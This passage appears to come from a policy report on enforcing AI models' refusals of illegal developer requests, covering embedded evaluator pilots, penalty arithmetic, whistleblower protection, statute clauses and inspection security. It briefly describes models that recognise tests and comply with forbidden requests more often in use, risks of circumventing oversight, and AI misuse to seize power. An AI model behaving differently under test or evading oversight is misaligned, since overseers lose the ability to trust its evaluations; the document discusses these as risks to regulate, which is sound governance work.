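| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal during training? |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

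Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter limits. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on each request for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board-level committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings, but the public would not see the results about internal models, which matter most for a refusal that is supposed to bind the developer.

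Critics have pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

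The terms are still better than a year earlier, when the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place a month later for controls, including those that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The announced terms also don't specify what the auditors may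 publish.

None of the announced assignments under these arrangements includes testing whether a model refuses illegal requests from its own developer. Most of the work at OpenAI addresses the risk that a model will disobey the company, while a required refusal is meant to prevent the company from misusing an obedient model. METR probably has enough access at Anthropic to examine both risks, if it chose to and Anthropic didn't object.

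Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a format that would suit checks on required refusals. A developer makes a specific safety claim, and the evaluators try to disprove it and publish the result. The claim could be that no copy of the model outside a declared list will help a company executive with certain crimes.

### What a fine has to outweigh

A company deciding whether to evade a requirement can compare its likely gain with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose evasion would earn a developer $500 million, the fine is $2 billion, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The expected penalty is $200 million, so a developer that cared only about money would cheat.

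Lawmakers could raise the fine above $5 billion or the chance of detection above 25 percent. A very large fine is easy to write into a statute, but courts may hesitate to impose it and some companies could not pay it. Better detection costs money, but with a $2 billion fine, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 30 percent adds $400 million to the expected penalty, far more than a team of inspectors would cost.

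Cheating is also more likely to be detected the longer it continues. If the chance of detection is 10 percent each year, cheating that lasts five years has about a 41 percent chance of being discovered, and the expected penalty rises to about $820 million. But the managers who made the decision may have left by then. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars for a decision its engineering managers had made a decade earlier. Holding named executives personally liable would partly address this problem.

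This arithmetic doesn't apply to the most serious case, in which someone uses an AI model to seize power illegally. That person isn't comparing sums of money, and if he succeeds, he may control the prosecutors. A fine could still deter the company's ordinary managers from preparing a model without refusals, or from ignoring a colleague who was preparing one. But the law would have to rely mainly on checks that work before anyone uses the model.

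### Protecting the people who know

An engineer who has been asked to remove a model's refusals knows more than any test could reveal. If she reports the request, she may lose her job and, in a small field, perhaps her career.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* says the company does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and it includes a section on reporting to outsiders. The policy is worth having, but it is weak protection against the company's own leaders, who can change it and who would be the subject of the complaint.

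California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, legally protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act to certain authorities or superiors, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only trains models might not qualify. The act also defines catastrophic risk largely as the risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from particular kinds of incident, and an executive's quiet attempt to get illegal help might not meet that definition.

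A law requiring refusals should therefore protect anyone who works on the models, including contractors and embedded evaluators, when they report any suspected violation. It should void confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports. At Volkswagen, the objections went up the chain of command but not outside the company. The law also needs an outside office that can receive secret technical material, because an engineer can hardly prove her case without sharing such material.

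Rewards for whistleblowers can also help. The US auto safety regulator may pay them between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported the company's handling of engine defects. Rewards may encourage some weak claims, but they make detection more likely without adding inspectors.

### What a statute would need to say

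Apart from a short list of the requests a model must refuse, a workable statute would need at least five further clauses.

| Subject | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Internal copies | The duty covers every sufficiently capable copy, released or not. |
| Updates | The developer reports changes to parameters, filters or standing instructions, and repeats the tests after any that could affect refusals. |
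| Test detection | The model may not comply with forbidden requests much more often in use than under test, whatever the cause. |
| Disclosure | The developer declares known differences, relevant training and all copies without the refusal. Leaving something out is itself a violation. |
| Permitted exceptions | Named people may use copies without the refusal for declared safety research, in a closed environment and for a limited time. |

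The clause on internal copies would do the most to make a refusal bind the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already applies its risk assessments to some, but not all, internal models for risks related to circumventing oversight. The law would have to cover the "helpful-only" copies made for safety testing, with an exception for that testing. Logging each use of these copies where the company's executives cannot alter the record would make misuse much riskier.

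The clause on test detection would cover a model that learned on its own to recognize tests, which the EU's ecodesign ban does not. The law should also require developers to check whether their models behave differently in tests, and lower the penalty for those that report what they find.

The vague exception for protecting the engine caused the most trouble in Europe's diesel rules. A similarly vague exception for "security" or "research" could let a developer keep an unrestricted model for nearly any purpose. The developer should have to ask before keeping such a model and say who will use it.

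The updates clause also needs limits, because a developer may change filters and instructions every week, and a full examination each time would be excessive. Automatic tests could cover small changes, with a closer examination after further training.

### What inside access costs

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. The assessors conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data. If six companies each released five important versions a year, assessing every version this way would take about 15 full-time people. Their salaries would be tiny compared with the cost of training a model, but few people have the skills, and the companies being inspected compete to hire them.

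Checks also need funding. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The same report mentions critics who see possible conflicts of interest, point to the auditing industry's failings, and want stronger government regulation. If developers paid a levy to a regulator that chose the evaluators, they would fund the checks without picking their own examiners.

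Security is the more serious objection. A thief who stole a leading model's parameters could remove its refusals, so a badly protected inspection could cause the harm the law was meant to prevent. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

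If examiners work on the developer's premises and equipment, as in OpenAI's pilots, the parameters don't have to be sent anywhere. But the developer can see what the examiners look at and read their test questions, and it could train the next version on those questions. Examiners would have to write new questions for each round, and they might need a sealed on-site computer that the developer could inspect beforehand but not watch during the test.
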